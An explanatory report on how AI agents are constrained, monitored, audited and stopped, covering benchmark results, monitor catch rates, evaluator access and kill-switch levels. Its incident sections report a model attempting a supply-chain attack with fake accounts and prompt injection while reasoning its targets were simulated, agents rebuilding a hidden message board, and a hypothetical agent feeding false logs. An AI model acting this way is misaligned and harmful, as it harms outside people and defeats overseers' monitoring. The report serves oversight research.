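The reply is correct when its conditions hold, as they do for some agents. A cloud agent can gain only so much by overspending in one month, and the provider's bill will reveal the overspending. The conditions are much less plausible for an agent that works for months on tasks nobody has listed, because its possible gains have no obvious limit, or for one that can edit the logs its monitor reads, because its chance of being caught has no minimum.

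Very large penalties also cause problems. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions and the penalty is 1,000, each harmless action carries an expected penalty of 20, and the agent learns to avoid any work worth less than that. Besanson adds that a huge M makes the reward signal numerically unstable. A penalty also has no effect on what the agent learns until the violation occurs in training. If the violation occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 has a 90% chance of not including it.

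Lexicographic priority is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues concede that a literal "do not kill" might forbid an AI from driving, since every trip carries some chance of a fatal accident. A cloud agent that ranked "never lose customer data" above everything else could refuse to restart a failing database for the same reason. The designer could tell it to ignore risks below one in a million, but the agent would then be accepting a small risk of data loss for convenience, a trade-off the priority was supposed to rule out. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the command is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. They leave building such preferences into a real system to future work.

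### From penalties to dispositions

Language models have no λ that an operator can turn up. In a common method of training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. After training, the penalties no longer apply, and only the tendencies they produced remain. If a new deployment doubles the temptation to break a rule, the developer can raise the penalty to match only by training the model again.

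The model may ask before deleting things out of learned habit, without weighing gains against penalties. That habit could hold even when the gain from not asking would outweigh the fine in the example above. But it can also fail in a situation that looks unlike the ones in training, even when the model has nothing to gain.

A model's learned preferences depend on what its training examples contained. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if the preference data leave out whether the person had ordered a shutdown, the learned preference follows whichever choice was more common. Similarly, if examples of deletions didn't record whether an engineer had approved each one, the model could learn that deleting is generally fine, or generally wrong, but not that it depends on approval.

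Instructions are much easier to change than training, but they work only through the tendencies the model learned in training. Besanson ranks four places to put a constraint by how well it holds. The prompt is the weakest, and Besanson calls a regulatory rule that exists only there "an aspiration". The code that plans and dispatches the agent's actions is stronger, followed by the tools themselves. The strongest place is in systems outside the agent's process, such as the cloud provider's permissions.

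A rule instilled by training is a soft constraint in the sense used here, however it is worded. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, uses the term "hard constraints" for a short list of things Claude should never do. Anthropic trains Claude to follow these rules, which may make them very strong soft constraints. They are worded much like a lexicographic priority, since Claude isn't supposed to trade them off against other goals, but people have to test whether Claude actually behaves that way.

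### ControlBench

Li and colleagues built a test called ControlBench to measure how often agents continue despite a rule against it or a stop signal. It has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories, such as gathering information about internal systems or keeping unauthorized access to a machine. Each task combines an objective with a control condition, a restricted behavior and a criterion for failure. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents.

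Without added safeguards, the agents failed on 63% of tasks. Adding public safety "skills", which are packages that give an agent extra information or abilities, lowered this to 58%. A system that selected skills automatically lowered it to 59%. With 900 tasks, the drop from 63% is probably real, but the difference between the two safeguards is too small to show which works better. In the information-gathering category, the agents failed on at least 90% of tasks in every setting.

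These rates don't describe everyday use. Li and colleagues generated the tasks with jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts, then selected the ones that posed a real conflict. They also counted an agent as failing if it gave usable help or continued unsafe planning, even when it took no forbidden action. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a leading model.

ControlBench shows that the added skills helped little. They were meant to influence an agent that could still choose its own route, and agents often responded to a restriction by taking a safer-looking step toward the same goal. Li and colleagues didn't test a gate that blocked the actions themselves, so their figures can't show how much better one would have worked.

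### The UK AISI incident

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber misuse safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

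In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's coding assistants with a prompt injection. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, and cautions that its own evaluation design was partly responsible for the attack.

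During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained the attack. They summarised the session up to just before the attack, as agent programs do with long sessions, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model resume, with a simulator answering its commands. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

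After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction worked much better than the facts had, but 3 in 25 is a high failure rate for an explicit prohibition. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. Developers usually put such instructions in the system prompt or the user's message, where the model might have followed them more reliably.

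Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven tested this way often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's behavior as a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, it found a file of instructions for Claude in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos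 5 also made these mistakes more often than less capable Anthropic models did, which suggests that the cause was not simply a lack of ability.

Mythos 5 often concluded that the rule didn't apply, or didn't consider harm at all, whereas the agent in the example of the fine knows it is breaking a rule and accepts the penalty. A larger penalty or a lexicographic priority on never attacking real people wouldn't necessarily have helped, because both depend on the agent recognizing that it is about to attack a real person.

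The explanation is still uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored completing tasks, and that lessons about harm carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult work, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training that would settle it. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove the behavior.

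Faulty reasoning of this kind can also weaken monitoring. In a separate incident at Anthropic involving Mythos 5, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behavior because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. The excuse lowers p in the earlier formula.

The researchers built 100 simulated security challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and recorded the main reason it gave when it didn't.

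| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

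Of the two zeros at the bottom, Opus 5.5's deserves more trust. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly saw no workable way to do it. GPT-5.5's record could get worse if the attack were easier or the model more capable.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models suspected that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. They may behave well because they are better aligned, or because they recognize the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it said that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

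In July, AISI had reported that in another analysis of its cyber tests, every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. If so, developers can make these soft constraints considerably stronger, but they have to test each new model, since a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

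### What soft constraints cover

Soft constraints are still worth having, mainly because they can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for. A gate on deletions would let a model shorten the retention period on the nightly cleanup job, but a model that understands what customer records are for might ask first. In AISI's simulated challenges, no gate kept the models from their targets, and nobody had written a rule about each outside project they might come across. Opus 5 still rejected an attack on one such project as "categorically out of scope", and it attempted delivery in only 1% of runs.

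Penalties also allow exceptions. If a company's website gets a month's worth of orders in one weekend, the company may be happy to pay $700 over budget for another server. A gate would block the purchase anyway, while an agent that is penalized for overspending can weigh the penalty against the value of the orders. Besanson's design has a separate class of soft constraints for limits like this, which the agent may exceed for a stated penalty.

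Good dispositions also make gates less likely to fail, because the agent tests them less often. If a gate lets through one forbidden request in 1,000 and training cuts the agent's attempts from 2,000 to 20, the chance that at least one gets through falls from about 86% to about 2%. This assumes that the remaining attempts are no harder for the gate to catch, which may not be true, since the attempts that remain after training could be the ones that look most innocent.

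Besanson gives three conditions under which rewards are enough without separate constraints: every action can be reversed without any loss, no outside obligation applies, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. An agent that drafts internal status reports comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but one that can delete a customer database doesn't, however well it behaved in testing.

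## Can access decisions, audits and human review be relied on?

Governance controls rely on people to decide whether a coding assistant, for example, may read a company's source code, and to notice if it misuses that access. People are fairly good at making a few careful decisions in advance. They are much worse at spotting a rare dangerous action in a long stream of harmless ones, and agents create a great deal of this monitoring work.

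### Granting access and approving actions

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the privileges its job requires. To apply this to the cloud account, the owner has to list the agent's tasks before issuing a key, then grant only the permissions those tasks need.

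The owner tends to give the agent too many permissions rather than too few. Somebody complains the same day if a missing permission stops the agent's work, but excess permissions have no visible effect until the agent misuses one. Expiry dates help because a permission without one lasts until someone remembers to remove it. A permission to delete databases during a two-hour migration, for example, should lapse after two hours. The owner can also check each quarter which permissions the agent has used and withdraw most of the others.

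Saltzer and Schroeder also favored locks that need two keys, with different people responsible for each. A company can do the same by requiring a second person's approval. For example, when an engineer asks for a deletion, a colleague responsible for the data has to approve it before the program carries it out. If nobody answers by the deadline, the program should drop the request. Otherwise, requests that the colleague was too busy to review would be approved by default.

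If two approvers each miss 10% of harmful requests and judge independently, both will miss only 1%. But if the second approver signs without looking half the time because a colleague has already signed, the pair will miss 5.5%. A second approver also adds little if both are inattentive. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers blocked about 5% of dangerous commands. Two independent approvers who were that inattentive would still let about 90% through.

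### Keeping a log

The program that runs the agent should record each action in storage the agent can't change before carrying the action out. Engineers have to set this up before the agent starts work, and the security team has to keep the records for as long as a problem might take to appear. Somebody also has to check that the logging still works.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and the company went eleven months without noticing. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, which removed some of the evidence that could have shown whether anyone took advantage.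 ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from biological weapons.

A simple routine might have caught this within a day. An engineer sends a harmless test request that the filter should block, using the same route as real users, and checks that the request is blocked and logged.

### A million actions a day

Monitoring means checking actions as they happen or soon afterwards, usually with a model that raises alerts for people to review. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises

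10 × 0.90 + 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 9 + 10,000

alerts. Only about one alert in 1,100 is real, even though the monitor is right about 99% of the time. The tenth harmful action never reaches a reviewer.

At two minutes per alert, the reviews take about 334 hours a day. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours per shift, the company needs 56 reviewers on duty every day, or about 78 on staff if each gets two days off a week. Each reviewer reads around 180 alerts per shift and finds a real case about once every six shifts.

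If the program carries out flagged actions while they wait for review, a deletion may be finished hours before anyone reads the alert. Holding the actions until someone reviews them avoids this, but also delays 1% of the agents' harmless work.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more attacks. A monitor that caught 99% of harmful actions would add about one real case a day and leave the workload almost unchanged. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the number of reviewers on duty from 56 to about six. The company could also add a second model that checks each alert. If it kept 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would get about 108 alerts a day, eight of them real. One or two people could handle that, but the system would miss one more harmful action a day. These figures assume that the two models don't make the same mistakes, which may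 be optimistic if they are similar language models.

OpenAI's responders must now pause flagged activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. This is a good default, because a slow response leads to a pause. But at 10,000 alerts a day, about 14 people would have to be reviewing at all times to keep up. The rule is practical only if the monitor raises far fewer false alarms than the one in this example, and each unnecessary pause gives managers a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

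### How well people oversee machines

The calculation above assumes that reviewers recognize a real case when they see one, which psychologists have good reason to doubt. In an experiment Norman Mackworth published in 1948, observers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped noticeably after the first half hour.

Rarity makes this worse. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reports that people searching images resembling baggage scans missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the example above, fewer than 0.1% of alerts are real. Reading logs is a different task from searching images, but if reviewers also missed 30%, they would find about six of the nine real cases.

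People also rely too heavily on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave participants a simulated flight task. When a mostly reliable automated aid missed an event, participants using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it. A reviewer who trusts a monitor could similarly overlook whatever it doesn't flag and accept its explanation of whatever it does.

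Newer studies suggest that expertise makes human review more reliable, but not reliable enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to about 46%. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, analyzed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where people were the stronger partner. This is a reason to send reviewers the cases where they have information the monitor lacks, such as whether a customer asked for a deletion.

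In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. Green argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the human overseers. Green would instead require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

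Green studied government decision tools, many of which advise an official on one case at a time. The problem is probably worse with agents that take thousands of actions an hour, because reviewers have less time for each one. But a company can measure its reviewers' performance directly by inserting fake harmful actions into the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can be an effective control, but only if the designers build the system for it and can argue that it works. They warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision adds only "a veneer of human oversight".

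### What monitoring catches at Anthropic

Anthropic has published figures on how well its monitoring works, and Axios reports that it caught 50% of malicious behavior. Anthropic tested the monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in every one.

The monitoring caught the other 12 attacks in one to nine of the ten trials, so the average catch rate in a single trial must have been between 23% and 47%. The 50% figure makes sense if it counts every attack caught at least once, but a real attack may happen only once. At that rate, the monitor in the example above would flag two to five of the ten harmful actions instead of nine. However, Anthropic designed these attacks as a test, so they may be harder or easier to spot than real ones.

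A monitor can only flag actions it covers, so coverage matters as much as the catch rate. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) classes offline monitoring as asynchronous and lists it separately from measures that block actions, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes.

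According to Axios, the outside evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) then assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

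This is a fairly weak basis for relying on the monitoring. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, that reassurance won't last as the models improve. The review was also lightweight, since Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review, though it made no redactions.

### Internal audit

An internal auditor uses logs, access lists and approval records to check whether the other controls worked. The auditor should report to someone other than the manager of the team under review. The audit also needs a due date tied to a decision, such as the date the company plans to give an agent wider access.

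Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much work an audit can take. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of unauthorized access on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR.

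Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 77 working years to review the flagged transcripts, so an audit on this scale has to rely on a model. The result is reassuring, but it depends on the scan flagging the right transcripts and on Claude judging other Claude models correctly. The fourth incident also suggests that outside evaluation is useful because a company may check its records more carefully when it has to hand them over.

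### Who pays the auditor

Commercial pressure can distort an audit even if nobody lies. A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can choose a more agreeable one next time. Managers may also narrow the audit's scope, delay the evaluator's access or schedule it for after the launch it was supposed to inform.

The best evidence on whether audits can be relied on comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited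 polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pooled payment contributed.

AI evaluation mostly lacks such a system. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

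Auditors of AI companies also have no equivalent of an emissions limit to check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support the audits being discussed. Companies rarely make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to treating an evaluator's overall verdict on risk like a financial audit. It applies much less to factual questions, such as whether a filter was running or whether monitoring covers every internal agent. Auditors can already answer these, and checking whether the filter was running would have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month gap.

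### What embedded evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and see more than outsiders can. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ even between evaluators at the same company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

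| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Publication | No company veto | Two public reports | One public report, covering released models only |
| What the company may redact or ask to redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

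All three evaluators may disclose whether redactions affected their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why this right matters. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up their work.

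By contrast, the four developers covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The autumn assessment concerned how Anthropic speeds up its own research, which competitors would want to know, so deeper access may bring heavier redaction. Readers then have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see, which is the situation Cotra warns about.

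OpenAI's terms restrict Transluce more. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could therefore act on a problem that the public never hears about. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce embeds.

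Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. That delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but it mostly protects the company when the finding is an unfavorable conclusion about its conduct.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. It can publish what it learns in conversations only if OpenAI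 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may disclose that OpenAI declined. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two outside organizations that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

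OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" after firing three safety researchers, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

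The dispute is about what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right. A company needs to be able to enforce confidentiality, including among its safety staff. But evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may say less if they think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator. Written rules on what staff may share, agreed before an assessment begins, would reduce that risk and make real breaches easier to prove.

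### When an audit comes in time

An audit prevents a harm only if people can find the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes irreversible. If the cloud agent deletes a database in four seconds, a monthly log review can only establish what happened. The same review could stop most of a slow, three-month leak of customer records, provided the reviewer recognizes the leak and someone has the authority to intervene.

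An audit can also prevent fast harms if it examines the controls before they are needed. If an auditor finds in March that the backups don't restore, the company can fix them before an agent deletes data in April. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about models. Evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. An evaluator inside the company might have asked in May why agents were using a message board. That would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had then stopped the tests, and it didn't stop them when its own responders found the board in June.

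## What does it take to stop a running AI system, and who may order it?

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board that later figured in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, about eight weeks later. It could have halted its agents at any point, because it controlled the computers they ran on, but it hadn't yet understood how serious their behavior was.

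### From detection to confirmation

Stopping an AI system takes five stages: a person or a monitor detects a problem, a person or a rule decides that it justifies a stop, the order reaches whoever controls the mechanism, the mechanism acts, and somebody confirms that the system has stopped. Harm continues until the mechanism has acted, so a delay in any of the first four stages adds to it. If the stop fails, the time it takes to notice and try again adds to it too.

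Suppose the cloud agent starts copying customer records to an outside server at 50 records a second. A monitor raises an alert after 10 minutes, and the engineer on duty takes 30 minutes to decide. Reaching the person who can revoke the agent's key takes another 5 minutes, and revoking it takes 35 seconds. By then the agent has copied about 137,000 records. Revoking the key instantly would protect 1,750 of those records, while deciding in 5 minutes instead of 30 would protect 75,000.

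The Hugging Face incident shows why confirmation matters. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, the rebuild wiped the agents' message board as a side effect. By July 8 the agents had made a new board by writing messages into directory names. The leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the first board, so they had no reason to check whether it stayed gone.

A company can shorten the decision by pausing flagged activity first and investigating afterwards. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the activity keeps running while responders check the alert. If p is the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that an earlier stop would prevent and K the cost of a needless pause, pausing first is better when pH > (1 − p)K. With 1% of alerts real and a needless pause costing $500, H has to exceed $49,500. An agent with access to the customer database can do that much harm in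 half an hour, unlike one that drafts status reports.

Earlier detection helps only if something can act on it in time. Perez cites *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), in which a simple monitor flagged 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. If an agent takes a step every two seconds, that is about seven seconds' warning, which is long enough for an automatic stop but too short for a person to act.

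### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and agents

People have been stopping dangerous machines for a long time, and Perez compares AI agents with three older cases.

An escalator is the simplest case because the hazard is visible, stopping is usually safe, and anyone may press the stop button. But when an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man in February 2026, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing it. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The button was available both times, but one case can't show that the campaign made the difference.

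At a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. The workers who notice a hazard may not be allowed to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator order one. Operators can also misread the evidence. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, but staff blamed a familiar drainage problem. A gas release then killed four workers.

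Stopping one train affects the trains behind it. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoky carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. It had worked as designed, but nobody had told them so, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

An AI agent is hard to stop because the model provider, the company using the agent and the cloud provider can each stop only part of the system. The agent may also resist being stopped.

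An agent may also obey the wrong person. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A stop command should therefore go through a channel that verifies who sent it, and something other than the agent should enforce it.

A company should let more people stop a system when a mistaken stop would do less harm. It could let any employee pause the cloud agent, because a needless pause wastes perhaps an hour of work, but it should let far fewer people shut down the servers that run its website.

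### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1.

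These categories carry over fairly well to software. Suppose the cloud agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new database, and for each account it deletes the old record before writing the new one. In a category 0 stop, the surrounding program ends the process and revokes the key at once, which could leave one account in neither database. In a category 1 stop, the program finishes the current account and then revokes the key. In a category 2 stop, it finishes the account and waits, with the key still valid. The agent is then easy to resume, but if it is restarted by mistake, it still has access.

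A controlled stop gives the system more time to do harm. If engineers suspect that the agent is acting against them, they should have ordinary code, rather than the model, finish the current account, and they should set a deadline. If the code hasn't finished within, say, ten seconds, the program can switch to a category 0 stop.

Regulators make similar choices. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

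### Where to stop an AI system

In *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, who work with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe the levels at which people could interrupt an AI system. Each level has an owner with technical control, who may not be the system's developer. Most levels allow both narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block one address or many.

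Perez lists six places where people can halt an agent. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. The table combines these accounts.

| Level | Who can act | Collateral damage | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Company using the agent | One user's unfinished work | Other sessions |
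| A credential or tool | That company, or the service that issued the credential | Other programs that share it | The agent, using another key or route |
| The surrounding program's server | That company or its cloud provider | Other software on the server | The model, and copies of the program elsewhere |
| The model service | Model provider | Every customer of that model | The program, with instructions already issued |
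| Chips | Their operator, or whoever licenses their use | Other work on those chips | Copies on other chips |
| A data center's network | Network and data center operators | Every online service in the building | Computation inside, and any connection they missed |
| A whole data center | Its operator | Every customer in the building | Copies in other data centers |
| Grid power | Utility or grid operator | Other users of the supply | The data center, on backup power |

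Stopping an agent at any of these levels does not undo what it has already done, such as sending emails or making payments.

Starting with the narrowest stop and broadening it after each failure takes time. If a team needs ten minutes to try one level and confirm the result, the fourth level takes effect at least half an hour after the first attempt. That delay may be acceptable for a slow leak, but if an agent is breaking into other companies, the team should start with a broader stop or act at several levels at once. It should make that choice before an incident.

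Feldgoise and colleagues suggest answering several questions before ordering a stop: where the incident originates, what is the least disruptive action that would end it, who controls that mechanism, how officials can reach them, and how to verify the result. A company can prepare most of these answers, but it may not learn the origin in time. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't ask anyone to stop the agents because it didn't know whose they were.

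### Chips and power supplies

If a system's developer can't or won't stop it, the remaining options are mostly physical. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip. Each block checks for a valid cryptographic license and prevents the chip from working normally without one. A random number in each request prevents anyone from reusing an old license. The large number of blocks makes it harder for an attacker with physical access to disable them all.

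As Perez points out, proposals of this kind reverse the usual default, because the chip stops unless somebody renews its authorization. Nobody has to reach every data center during an emergency, but the stop still isn't fast. If licenses last 24 hours, a refusal to renew takes effect after 12 hours on average. Hourly licenses reduce that to 30 minutes, but then a licensing outage of more than an hour stops every chip that depends on the service, including those used in hospitals. The proposal also covers only chips that manufacturers build with these blocks, so it wouldn't help with chips already in data centers.

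Colgan and colleagues, in a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, conclude that US officials couldn't quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a moderately dangerous AI system running on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, while giving the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

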